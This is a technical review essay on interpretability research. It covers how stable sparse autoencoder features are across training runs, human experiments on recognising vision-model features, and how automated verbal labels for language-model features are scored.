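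Removing stable features, the ones that reappear, damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The researchers removed more unstable features because these are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent of stable features' labels.

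With longer training, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8 percent. The design of the SAE made more difference. With an older design that uses a sparsity penalty, 81 percent of features were stable and fewer than 1 percent were unstable, but the reconstructions captured 83 percent of the variance in the activations instead of 89 percent.

The unstable features differ from one SAE to the next but lie in much the same region of activation space. Each SAE may be choosing different directions within that region, as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different starts recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, while a feature from the plane had only about a one in four chance of reappearing.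 They caution that this mechanism may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a related explanation based on curves. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the days of the week form a loop. Moving an activation gradually from Wednesday to Thursday changes the model's output gradually, so the model appears to use the loop. An SAE often covers such a shape with features that each respond to one stretch, and many ways of dividing a loop into stretches are equally good. A different random start can shift the divisions, and a larger dictionary can make the stretches shorter, which would explain seed dependence and splitting.

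If this is right, people should form a concept of the whole loop, such as "day of the week", rather than of any one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues group features that are active together or that exclude one another. The groups sometimes recover a known loop, but features that respond to several things make the method unreliable.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored automatically written labels for the SAEs' features by how well the labels predicted where the features were active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained versions overlapped. One possible reason is that text already consists of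 recurring, sparse patterns, which a random network preserves.

The features themselves differed, though. In the random networks they mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while in the trained networks they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Trained models seem to have learned features, but good label scores can't establish this.

Checking whether features reappear across random starts is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the labels could still score well. This is the best evidence for the first premise, because it shows that the stable features depend on what the model learned, not just on the text or the way SAEs work.

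In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted what the SAE could learn rather than randomising the network. In one version, they kept each dictionary direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. The labels for this version scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This version also matched the fully trained SAE on a test of editing single facts, such as changing the country that a model associates with Paris without changing the language.

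This version is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it, which training can use. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance captured fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. The experiment is stronger evidence against the usual tests than against SAEs, and Korznikov and colleagues interpret it the same way.

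Their experiment with artificial data is more troubling. They created activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four captured about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, and the fourth, a Top-k SAE, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common, so the SAEs missed most of the rare ones. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations fairly well from parts that don't match the features that produced them.

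### The strong feature hypothesis

Much of the early enthusiasm for SAEs depended on a strong feature hypothesis, which many researchers assumed without stating. It holds that a model represents everything it uses in its computation as directions in its activations, and that a person can understand each direction by itself. A long enough list of features would then describe the model completely. Paulo and Belrose connect this view to the hope of listing all of a model's features and then checking that the model will never lie. A weaker hypothesis, that models represent many things this way, has good support.

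One objection is that the world doesn't come divided into simple concepts. "Dog" can be a single concept or a collection of breeds, and it's unclear which a model should have a feature for. At the extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every training example, which would give perfect reconstructions but explain nothing. The findings on splitting support this objection because researchers have found no dictionary size at which features stop splitting.

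Another objection is that some parts of a computation may mean nothing outside it. A program that repeats a step needs a counter, but nobody could work out what the counter is for by looking only at the program's inputs. A model may also have knowledge that none of its features represent, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit knowledge. A chess program may choose a move because it has searched through many continuations, without any part of the program representing why the move is better. These arguments concern what could be true of a network, and the SAE experiments don't show how common such cases are.

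A feature that has its own direction may still be hard to understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that even if an SAE has many sparse, nearly perpendicular directions, they may not match human concepts. In their tests on image models, the standard measures of interpretability didn't correlate with one another.

The strong hypothesis is probably false, but the first premise doesn't depend on it. People can have concepts of some of a model's features without a complete list, though without one they can't be sure that nothing important is missing.

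### Whether the tool is to blame

Defenders of SAEs can reply that the instability comes from the tool and that the model has a stable structure. The data support much of this reply. The unstable features in GPT-2 lie in a region that every SAE finds, and absorption appears even in artificial data whose true features are known. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary by pooling features from several SAEs and keeping the ones most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it had fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and captured nearly as much variance.

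But people form their concepts from what the tool shows them, so its faults carry over into those concepts. Agreement between SAEs also can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Absorption can make an SAE's descriptions sparser on any training run, so a "starts with S" feature might reappear in all 96 SAEs and have gaps in each. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic remedy: retraining the language model along with the SAE and forcing the directions apart, so that each activation has only one sparse description. This gives people stable features, but they are features of the altered model and not the original.

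One can also accept several overlapping vocabularies and use whichever suits the task, as Leask and colleagues recommend. This works well for dictionaries of different sizes, partly because one can often translate between them. When GPT-4o-mini saw only descriptions of a feature's simpler pieces, it picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. This approach doesn't help with SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights, since no task gives a reason to choose one over the other.

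Others point out that human categories split and overlap too. People use both "dog" and "greyhound" and consider both words valid. This is a fair defence of splitting, but not of absorption, because someone who learns the word "greyhound" doesn't stop calling greyhounds dogs. None of these experiments measured how much people's categories vary, so the comparison remains an analogy.

The first premise therefore holds for some features and not others, and a researcher can find out which by training several SAEs from different random starts. In GPT-2, about half of the features pass this test. The share may well be lower in the largest models, because the overlap shrank as dictionaries grew. The largest experiments of this kind used a model of 8 billion parameters and a dictionary of about 131,000 features, compared with 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet.

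## Whether people can recognise a feature in new images

A feature can reappear in every SAE without anyone being able to recognise it. The third premise requires that people who have seen an explanation of a feature can pick out new instances of it. Researchers have tested this most directly on image models, because a person can look at a few pictures that activate a feature and then try to recognise it in a new one. Language model features are usually explained with a short verbal label, which raises other problems.

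### Matching units to a list of concepts

Network dissection, an early way of measuring interpretability, hardly involved people. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Network Dissection*, matching units with nearly 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours that people had marked in a large set of images. They looked only at the places where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 percent, and gave each unit at most one concept, the one it overlapped with most. They rated a model as more interpretable when its units matched more concepts.

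A unit can fail this test just because the list lacks the right concept, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports features for ship masts and for the blaze on a dog's face that had no good match in a published set of labelled object parts. The threshold of 0.04 is also so low that a unit can pass when nobody could predict its behaviour.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing crowd workers 15 images with the most strongly activating areas highlighted and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, workers accepted 71 percent of the labels from network dissection and 91 percent of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 percent, respectively. These figures cover only units that people had already managed to describe.

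A label can fit the images that activate a unit most strongly without helping people predict how the unit will respond to new ones. For one unit, network dissection chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both could describe the same 15 images, but only "horizontal lines" would lead someone to expect the unit to respond to a picture of window blinds. Researchers had to show people new images to find out what they would predict and whether they would be right.

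### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether people could predict which new images would activate units in GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent. The ten participants chose correctly 92 percent of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82 percent when they were synthetic images that an algorithm had optimised to activate the unit. With no examples, they scored close to chance.

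In a second experiment with 23 people, those familiar with image models did no better than lay participants. It also made little difference whether the researchers picked units at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret.

But the researchers made the task as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on how much the examples could help. One of the two new photographs was always among those that activated the unit most in the dataset, and the other was among those that activated it least.

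*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to nine models, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. People scored about 80 percent on every model when the examples were photographs. Scores did not improve with larger models or larger training sets, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was then almost a decade old.

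They then made the task slightly harder for two of the models by taking the new photographs from less extreme points in the unit's range. Scores fell sharply even in the mildest version, where the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so only about one image in a hundred activated the unit more. With synthetic examples, a small increase in difficulty brought people close to chance. Units that people found easy in the original version often became hard in the harder ones.

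People who had seen a unit's strongest examples and were then tested on weaker ones had a concept that covered only the top of the unit's range. It was too narrow for them to predict when the unit would be active on ordinary images. This holds even if the weaker examples contain a different pattern, which might make the test seem unfair. Zimmermann and colleagues reply to that objection that each unit's activations taper off smoothly, with no separate peak for the strongest images. This doesn't rule out a different pattern, since two unrelated patterns can together produce a smooth curve, and many single units are polysemantic.

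### What people score without useful examples

A participant can also pick the right photograph without knowing what the unit responds to. Suppose the nine least activating images all show corn, and so does one of the two new photographs. The participant can rule out the corn and pick the other photograph, whatever it shows. Borowski and colleagues had seen hints of this. Three of their participants said that the least activating images were important to their decisions, and the researchers were often surprised that people had found the right answer.

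Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They repeated the test on two of the nine models: ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, which splits an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. They kept the least activating images but replaced the most activating ones with images from the middle of the unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These replacements reveal little or nothing about what the unit responds to, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 percent. Instead, 62 participants scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

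The two models therefore need different baselines. In the original experiment, people scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. Subtracting each model's baseline reverses the order, leaving 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32.

| | Original score | Score with uninformative examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
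| ResNet-50 | 83% | 60.0% | 23 points |
| ViT-B/32 | 80% | 53.6% | about 26 points |

The reversal depends on how one makes the correction. Someone who starts from 60 percent can gain at most 40 points, and someone who starts from 53.6 percent can gain 46.4. People gained about 57 percent of the possible points on both models, so the models are equally interpretable by this measure. Whichever correction one uses, the raw scores can't rank models, and most of the differences Zimmermann and colleagues found between their nine models were too small to be significant even before this correction.

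Even allowing for the control, people gained more than 20 points from seeing informative examples, so they had learned something about what the units respond to, but less than the headline scores of 80 or 90 percent suggest.

### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks in which people cannot reach the answer by ruling out a wrong option. In one, people click where they think a feature is active in a new image. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

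The researchers applied the tasks to six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and ViT-B, learned to classify labelled photographs, which is called supervised training. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. ViT-S is the smallest, and the other five are all about the same size.

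For each model, the researchers trained a Top-k SAE on the activations of the last layer, with 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others. Using the same 559 photographs for every model, each showing a different kind of thing, they found the three features that contributed most to the model's classification of each photograph. They left out any feature that was active on more than a tenth of all image patches. Because the same feature could be chosen for several photographs, this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. The test therefore covers features the model relies on, and compares features with similar roles in different models.

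For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and nine heatmaps showing where in those photographs it is active. The heatmaps come from RISE, a method that repeatedly hides parts of an image and records how the activation changes.

In the clicking task, participants also saw a new photograph and clicked on one point in it. The researchers made a heatmap of this photograph too, which the participants didn't see, and looked up its value at that point. They couldn't use the value itself as a score, since some features are active in one small spot and others across much of an image. Instead they used two fractions. Let p be the fraction of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and m the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. The score is then:

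s = 0.5 − 0.5 × (m − p) / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to floppy ears and the new photograph shows a dog on a lawn. The heatmap is bright around the ears and dark elsewhere, so 80 percent of its pixels are below the average and m is 0.8. A participant clicks near the edge of an ear, on a pixel brighter than 95 percent of the others. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.875. A click on the dog's back, on a pixel brighter than 60 percent of the others, would have scored 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.375. On any heatmap, the brightest pixel scores 1 and a pixel of average brightness scores 0.5.

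Random clicks can average less than 0.5, the score Colin and colleagues call the chance level. In this example, four in five random clicks would land below the average and score 0.25 on average, while the fifth would score 0.75 on average, giving an overall average of 0.35. If the heatmap were more even, with m at 0.5, random clicks would average 0.5. Random clicks therefore score lower for features that are active in a small spot, which puts models with many such features at a slight disadvantage.

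In the description task, participants described the feature briefly and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers scored these descriptions for plausibility and agreement. To measure plausibility, they cropped each of the nine example photographs to the area around its brightest point and used a version of CLIP to score how well the description matched the crops. Descriptions paired with crops for other features score 0.19 on average, and the highest scores are about 0.35. To measure agreement, the researchers used a language model to score how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were.

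After excluding people who failed attention checks or practice trials, Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 participants.

### Results for six models

The table gives the median score for each model, with click scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Training | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
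| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

For every model, people usually clicked in roughly the right area, and their descriptions matched the examples better than descriptions of other features would. All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The three measures ranked the models similarly, which is reassuring because clicking on an image and writing a description are very different tasks.

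The size of the gap depends on the heatmaps, which are estimates of where a feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, HSIC, every model's score fell. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second place to fourth. DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed at the bottom. The finding that these two are harder to interpret than ViT-B is therefore safer than the broader claim that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones. A click test on the models that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built would avoid the problem, because individual pixels' contributions add up exactly to a feature's activation.

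Unstable features don't explain the scores either. Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model, and between 50 and 84 percent of features had a match in it. They used a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, where the studies of language models used 0.7. Leaving out the unmatched features changed no model's click score by more than about 3 points. DINOv2 had the largest share of stable features and the lowest click score, so features can be stable and still be hard for people to recognise.

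It is less clear how well the clicks measure recognition. Every participant saw an explanation, so nobody knows how well people would do without one. Features that matter for classifying a photograph of a dog are often active on the dog, so a person who always clicked on the most prominent object might score well above 50. Comparing models is still informative if this strategy works about equally well for all of them.

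The clicking task also implies that the feature is present and only requires people to locate it, so it can't show whether they would notice its absence. It doesn't test whether they can tell similar features apart either, because a click on a dog's ear scores well for any of a model's floppy-ear features. The task therefore partly supports the third premise but barely tests the second, that an explanation directs people to the right feature.

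The plausibility score has a different weakness. It compares a description with the same nine photographs that the participant saw, so a description can fit all nine and still be wrong about a new image. Agreement between participants also has this weakness, because people who have seen the same misleading examples may well make the same mistake.

The results cover only the last layer of each model, and features there may be easier to recognise than those in earlier layers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people scored higher on later layers in the forced-choice test for two models trained on images and text, but not for most of the other models.

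### Capability, locality and human categories

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of their three measures and a model's performance at classifying images, dividing them into labelled regions, or working out which regions belong to the same object. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent. A correlation in either direction would have been plausible, since more capable models might have features that are clearer to people, because they have learned more of the world's real structure, or stranger, because they have gone beyond it.

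Six models are too few to establish that more capable models tend to be harder to interpret. Every correlation between interpretability and performance on classification or region labelling was negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, where −1 would mean that the most capable model was always the least interpretable. If these values are close to the true correlations, the tendency is real and a larger study would detect it. The results are evidence against the hope that interpretability will improve on its own as models get better, and Zimmermann and colleagues also found no such improvement in their nine models.

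Two other properties did go together with interpretability. One is locality, meaning how far a feature's activity is confined to a small part of an image. Colin and colleagues measured it with a formula that gives 0 when a heatmap is equally bright everywhere and 1 when all the brightness is in a single pixel:

H = (√n − a / b) / (√n − 1)

Here n is the number of pixels, a is the sum of their values, and b is the square root of the sum of their squares. For a heatmap of four pixels with values 3, 1, 0 and 0, a is 4 and b is about 3.16, so the locality is about 0.74. A model's average locality correlated at 0.91 with its click score and 0.99 with plausibility. People can look for something specific, such as a beak or a wheel, when the bright area is small, but have to guess what the bright regions have in common when it is spread out.

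The formula doesn't consider where the bright pixels are, so four scattered spots get the same locality as four adjacent ones. When the researchers used a measure that depends on whether the bright areas are grouped together, the correlation with click scores was weaker and no longer significant. Locality and the click scores also both depend on the RISE heatmaps that participants saw, so errors in the heatmaps could affect both.

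Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar relationship across individual units and found no reliable one. This may be because they tested neurons, many of which probably respond to several patterns, so a neuron could be active in a small spot in every image and still confuse people. It may also be because their participants never had to say where a unit was active. Or the relationship may hold across models but not across the features of a single model.

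The other property is agreement with people about broad categories. Researchers can test this by asking people which of three things is the odd one out, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, and checking whether the model's activations lead to the same answer. On one such dataset, THINGS, models that agreed more with people had higher click scores (correlation 0.84). On a second dataset the correlation was 0.71, which wasn't significant. Agreement about fine distinctions, such as how alike two species of butterfly are, made no clear difference to click scores. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about broad categories, but it uses the same clicking protocol, so it adds little independent support.

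With only six models, even large correlations are uncertain. A standard exact test at the 5 percent level requires a rank correlation of about 0.89, so 0.84 is borderline. The researchers also tried several other properties, which makes it more likely that one would correlate strongly by chance. Locality and agreement with human categories may also be correlated across these models, which would make it impossible to tell which one matters.

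DINOv3's developers trained it to produce more local features, and it scored nearly 9 points higher on clicks than DINOv2 while performing well on other tasks. This is weak evidence that training for locality can improve it, because the two models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without this objective.

### Confidence without accuracy

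Of the six models, DINOv2 drew the highest confidence from people but had the lowest click score, the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. People found it easy to say what its features were, but their descriptions differed, and others who saw the same kind of explanation were relatively bad at finding the features in new images.

Confidence was a poor guide to which model was easier to interpret. However, it differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale between the highest and the lowest model, so this result does not show that confident people are usually mistaken. Confidence tracks accuracy better in other comparisons. For example, Borowski and colleagues found that people were both more accurate and more confident with photographs than with synthetic images.

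Still, the result should worry researchers who judge features by looking at them. An interpretability researcher who scans nine examples, names the feature and moves on is doing much the same as these participants, and has no more reason than they did to trust the feeling that the name is right. Colin and colleagues point out that researchers have treated DINOv2 as a good example of an interpretable model.

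### Single neurons and learned directions

The clicking task used only SAE features, so it can't show whether they are easier to recognise than neurons. *Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports a direct comparison in ResNet-50. The researchers took the 300 images that most activated each of 80 neurons and rewrote the layer's activations on those images as sums of a few directions, much as an SAE would. For each neuron, they kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Some participants then did the forced-choice test with the neurons and others with the directions.

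People did better with the directions than with neurons in all three experiments, which included 393 participants in total after exclusions, and the advantage was larger in deeper layers. Removing a direction also usually lowered the model's score for the class in question by more than removing a neuron did, so people didn't find the directions easier just because they were trivial.

Since this was a forced-choice test, ruling out the wrong answer could have helped here too. The second experiment made this harder by choosing least activating images that showed the same kinds of thing as the most activating ones. Participants couldn't, for example, rule out a picture of a monkey just by noticing that the unit had nothing to do with monkeys. They still did better with directions than with neurons. In the deepest layers, scores for neurons were much lower than in the first experiment, although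 the overall difference between the experiments wasn't significant. The researchers consider this control only partly successful, because they couldn't always find closely matching images.

They also caution that the test measures how alike a set of images looks, which they consider only a loose proxy for interpretability. The design probably gives directions some advantage, because each direction captures the most common part of what a neuron responds to and leaves out the rest. A decomposition is meant to do this, but someone who recognises that part may still know little about the neuron.

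Neurons are still easier to interpret than random directions. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The rotated layer contained the same information, but its units matched 80 percent fewer of the concepts on the list.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found that directions obtained by clustering activations in an early layer scored higher on an automatic measure than neurons or the features of a simple SAE. They scored each unit by how similar its five most activating images were to one another, according to another image model. This kind of similarity predicted people's choices in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments moderately well for early layers of ResNet-50 and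 less well for later ones, so they limited the rest of their analysis mainly to an early layer. They didn't test people on the directions found by clustering.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked people about SAE features, but only for their opinions. They showed 38 volunteers the ten images that most activated a unit, with the relevant areas highlighted, and asked them to rate how interpretable the unit was on a five-point scale. Volunteers rated SAE features much higher than single channels (the equivalent of neurons in these models) in early and late layers. Some features also got higher ratings with highlighting than without it, especially in early layers, where features respond to things like curves and backgrounds that are hard to spot in a whole photograph. Part of this increase may be a statistical effect, because the researchers looked mainly at features that had received low ratings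 without highlighting, and such features tend to get higher ratings from a second group even without highlighting.

The DINOv2 result shows that ratings like these can't replace a test of recognition. But the ratings agree with the forced-choice experiments, and together they are good evidence that people find learned directions easier to interpret than neurons.

### Recognising concepts that people already had

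Another recent experiment, *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026), got good results by starting from words. The researchers had a language model list visual attributes for each class of image, such as a yellow beak for a hornbill. Software then found these attributes in photographs, and the researchers used the matching regions to calculate a direction for each attribute in the activations of the model being studied. They showed 58 people a photograph with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of examples it belonged to, so someone guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

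People chose correctly 72 percent of the time. The figure was 58 percent with ACE, an older method that finds concepts by grouping similar pieces of images, and 34 percent with MCD, which looks for concepts in the model's activations. As with DINOv2, concepts could seem clearer than they were. By the researchers' measure, 62 percent of MCD's concepts were recognisable, but participants did little better than guessing at matching MCD's concepts to a new photograph.

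The comparison favours ConEx because its concepts began as phrases that people already understood. Someone who picks the right examples for "yellow beak" shows that the direction is close enough to a concept they already had. This can help check whether a model relies on beaks or on the background. It can't show whether people can form a concept of something the model has learned for itself, because the list of concepts left out any pattern without a ready description.

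## Whether a short verbal label conveys a feature

People who want to know what a language model's feature responds to often start with a short label written by another language model, such as "harmful requests". These labels are practical because a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to study by hand. But the reader has to work out from a few words which texts activate the feature.

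When researchers call a label good, they may mean that a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active, that a person can do so, or that a person finds it sensible after comparing it with the feature's examples. A label gives people a usable concept only if they can use it to predict where the feature is active, but most of the evidence concerns language models' predictions and people's opinions of labels.

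### How language models write and score labels

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) built a system for automated interpretation that other researchers now treat as a standard. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they then gave 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. In one case the passages included "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and the label described words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.

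The last step is to score the label. A language model reads it and tries to predict where the feature is active in other passages. There are three common versions of this test:

- simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the feature responds to each token, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations;
- detection: the scorer decides which whole passages activate the feature;
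- fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on those tokens.

Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, so guessing would score about 50 percent on detection and fuzzing. Their labels had a median score of about 75 percent on both, compared with 51 percent for random labels.

The three tests sometimes give different results for the same label. One label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90 percent on fuzzing and 43 percent on detection. It helped the scorer check whether a marked "is" was the right kind of token, but verbs like that occur in almost any passage, so it didn't help the scorer choose between passages. A label about web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a link but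 not the part of it that activated the feature. A reader with the label about verbs might know where to look for the feature in a passage but not whether it is there.

### How a broad label can get a high score

Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 passages. A reader uses its label to pick 120 passages, and the feature is active on 60 of them. The reader's precision, the share of picks that are right, is 50 percent. Their recall, the share of active passages they found, is 60 percent.

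The same reader would score about 80 percent on a balanced test of 50 activating and 50 silent passages. They would recognise 60 percent of the activating passages, or 30. They would also get nearly all of the 50 silent ones right, since they wrongly picked only 60 of the 9,900 silent passages in the full collection, about 0.6 percent. Those 60 mistakes made up half of their picks in the full collection, but the balanced test includes so few of the confusing passages that such mistakes barely affect the score.

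A second reader has a much broader label and picks 1,000 passages, including all 100 that activate the feature.

| | Picks | Correct picks | Precision | Recall | Overlap | Accuracy on balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 120 | 60 | 50% | 60% | 0.38 | 80% |
| Second reader | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 100% | 0.10 | 95% |

The balanced test ranks the second reader well above the first, even though nine in ten of the second reader's picks are wrong. According to Paulo and colleagues, most real features are active in less than 0.1 percent of the text, a tenth of the rate in this example, so a broad label would produce even more false picks for each correct one.

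Precision or recall alone can give a perfect score to a label that is too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. "Animal" has perfect recall because it covers every pet, and "dog" has perfect precision because every dog is a pet. The overlap score penalises both labels.

One way to catch overly broad labels is to have a language model write texts that fit a label and check whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this with labels from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a label about coding syntax and web development. A text about HTML fitted the label but didn't activate the feature at all, whereas a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. At the two layers tested in this model, Neuronpedia's default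 labels scored 21 and 28 out of 100. Labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model than the one that wrote the defaults, scored 40 and 49, so the weaker labelling model was part of the problem.

He and colleagues got 46 and 55 by training a model to write labels directly from a feature's direction. The training favoured labels whose texts activated the feature, which is close to what the test measures, so some of the gain was to be expected. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also generates labels from directions, and its method works on features and SAEs not used in its training. Labels will probably keep improving, but a label that helps a language model write activating texts may still not help a person.

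A more demanding test of a label includes sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) looked for such sentences in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. They report that automatic labels tend to be too broad and to miss when a feature responds to several patterns.

Even a fairly hard test of one label at a time can miss how a feature relates to its neighbours. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert compared two features side by side. One seemed to respond to every word starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except "state", and the other responded only to "state". This gap resembles those that absorption produces. Each label matched its feature's examples, so only the comparison revealed the gap. In the same study, interpretability scores had little influence on the experts' decisions.

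### Patterns in the strongest examples

Labels often come from the passages that activate a feature most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that such labels can mislead. They fed sentences to BERT, an older language model, and looked at the ones that most activated single neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meanings of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels included one about a character who takes a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Someone who had seen only one of these sets would have been confident about what the neuron did, but their description would not have fit the other two.

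The researchers then inspected sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets contained top sentences and which contained random ones. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. They also both found a pattern in 82 percent of the sets of top sentences for random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. Across four collections of text, neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

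This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close to one another and to share a topic or style. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space, so the top sentences form a different cluster in each collection. A pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the direction to represent that pattern.

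SAE features usually respond to fewer unrelated things than BERT neurons do, but their strongest examples can still be unrepresentative. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from its whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 93 percent on detection, and the narrower one scored 74 percent.

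Sampling examples from a feature's whole activation range produced better labels on average than using only the strongest examples, but not for every feature. For a feature about food, sampling the whole range produced a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 54 percent. Using the strongest examples produced a label that mentioned food and scored 89 percent. A reader who sees only the label can't tell which kind of mistake it might contain.

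### Tests that leave out the label

A label fails either because it is poorly worded or because the feature has no pattern that words could capture. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses an intruder test without labels to separate these possibilities. A person sees four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time.

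On 105 features from a small language model, people were right 64 percent of the time, and 78 percent when the examples came from the top of a feature's range. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. Many features therefore have a pattern that people can pick up from a few examples.

The people were Paulo and Belrose, who know far more about SAEs than most readers of labels. The format may also have helped them, because they highlighted the active tokens in the four activating passages but random tokens in the intruder, so the intruder may have stood out for its senseless highlighting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do well and badly on the same features as they did (correlation 0.83), which supports using language models for this test. Their scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with detection scores based on labels, so a feature that is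 clear from examples can have a label that does badly on detection, or vice versa.

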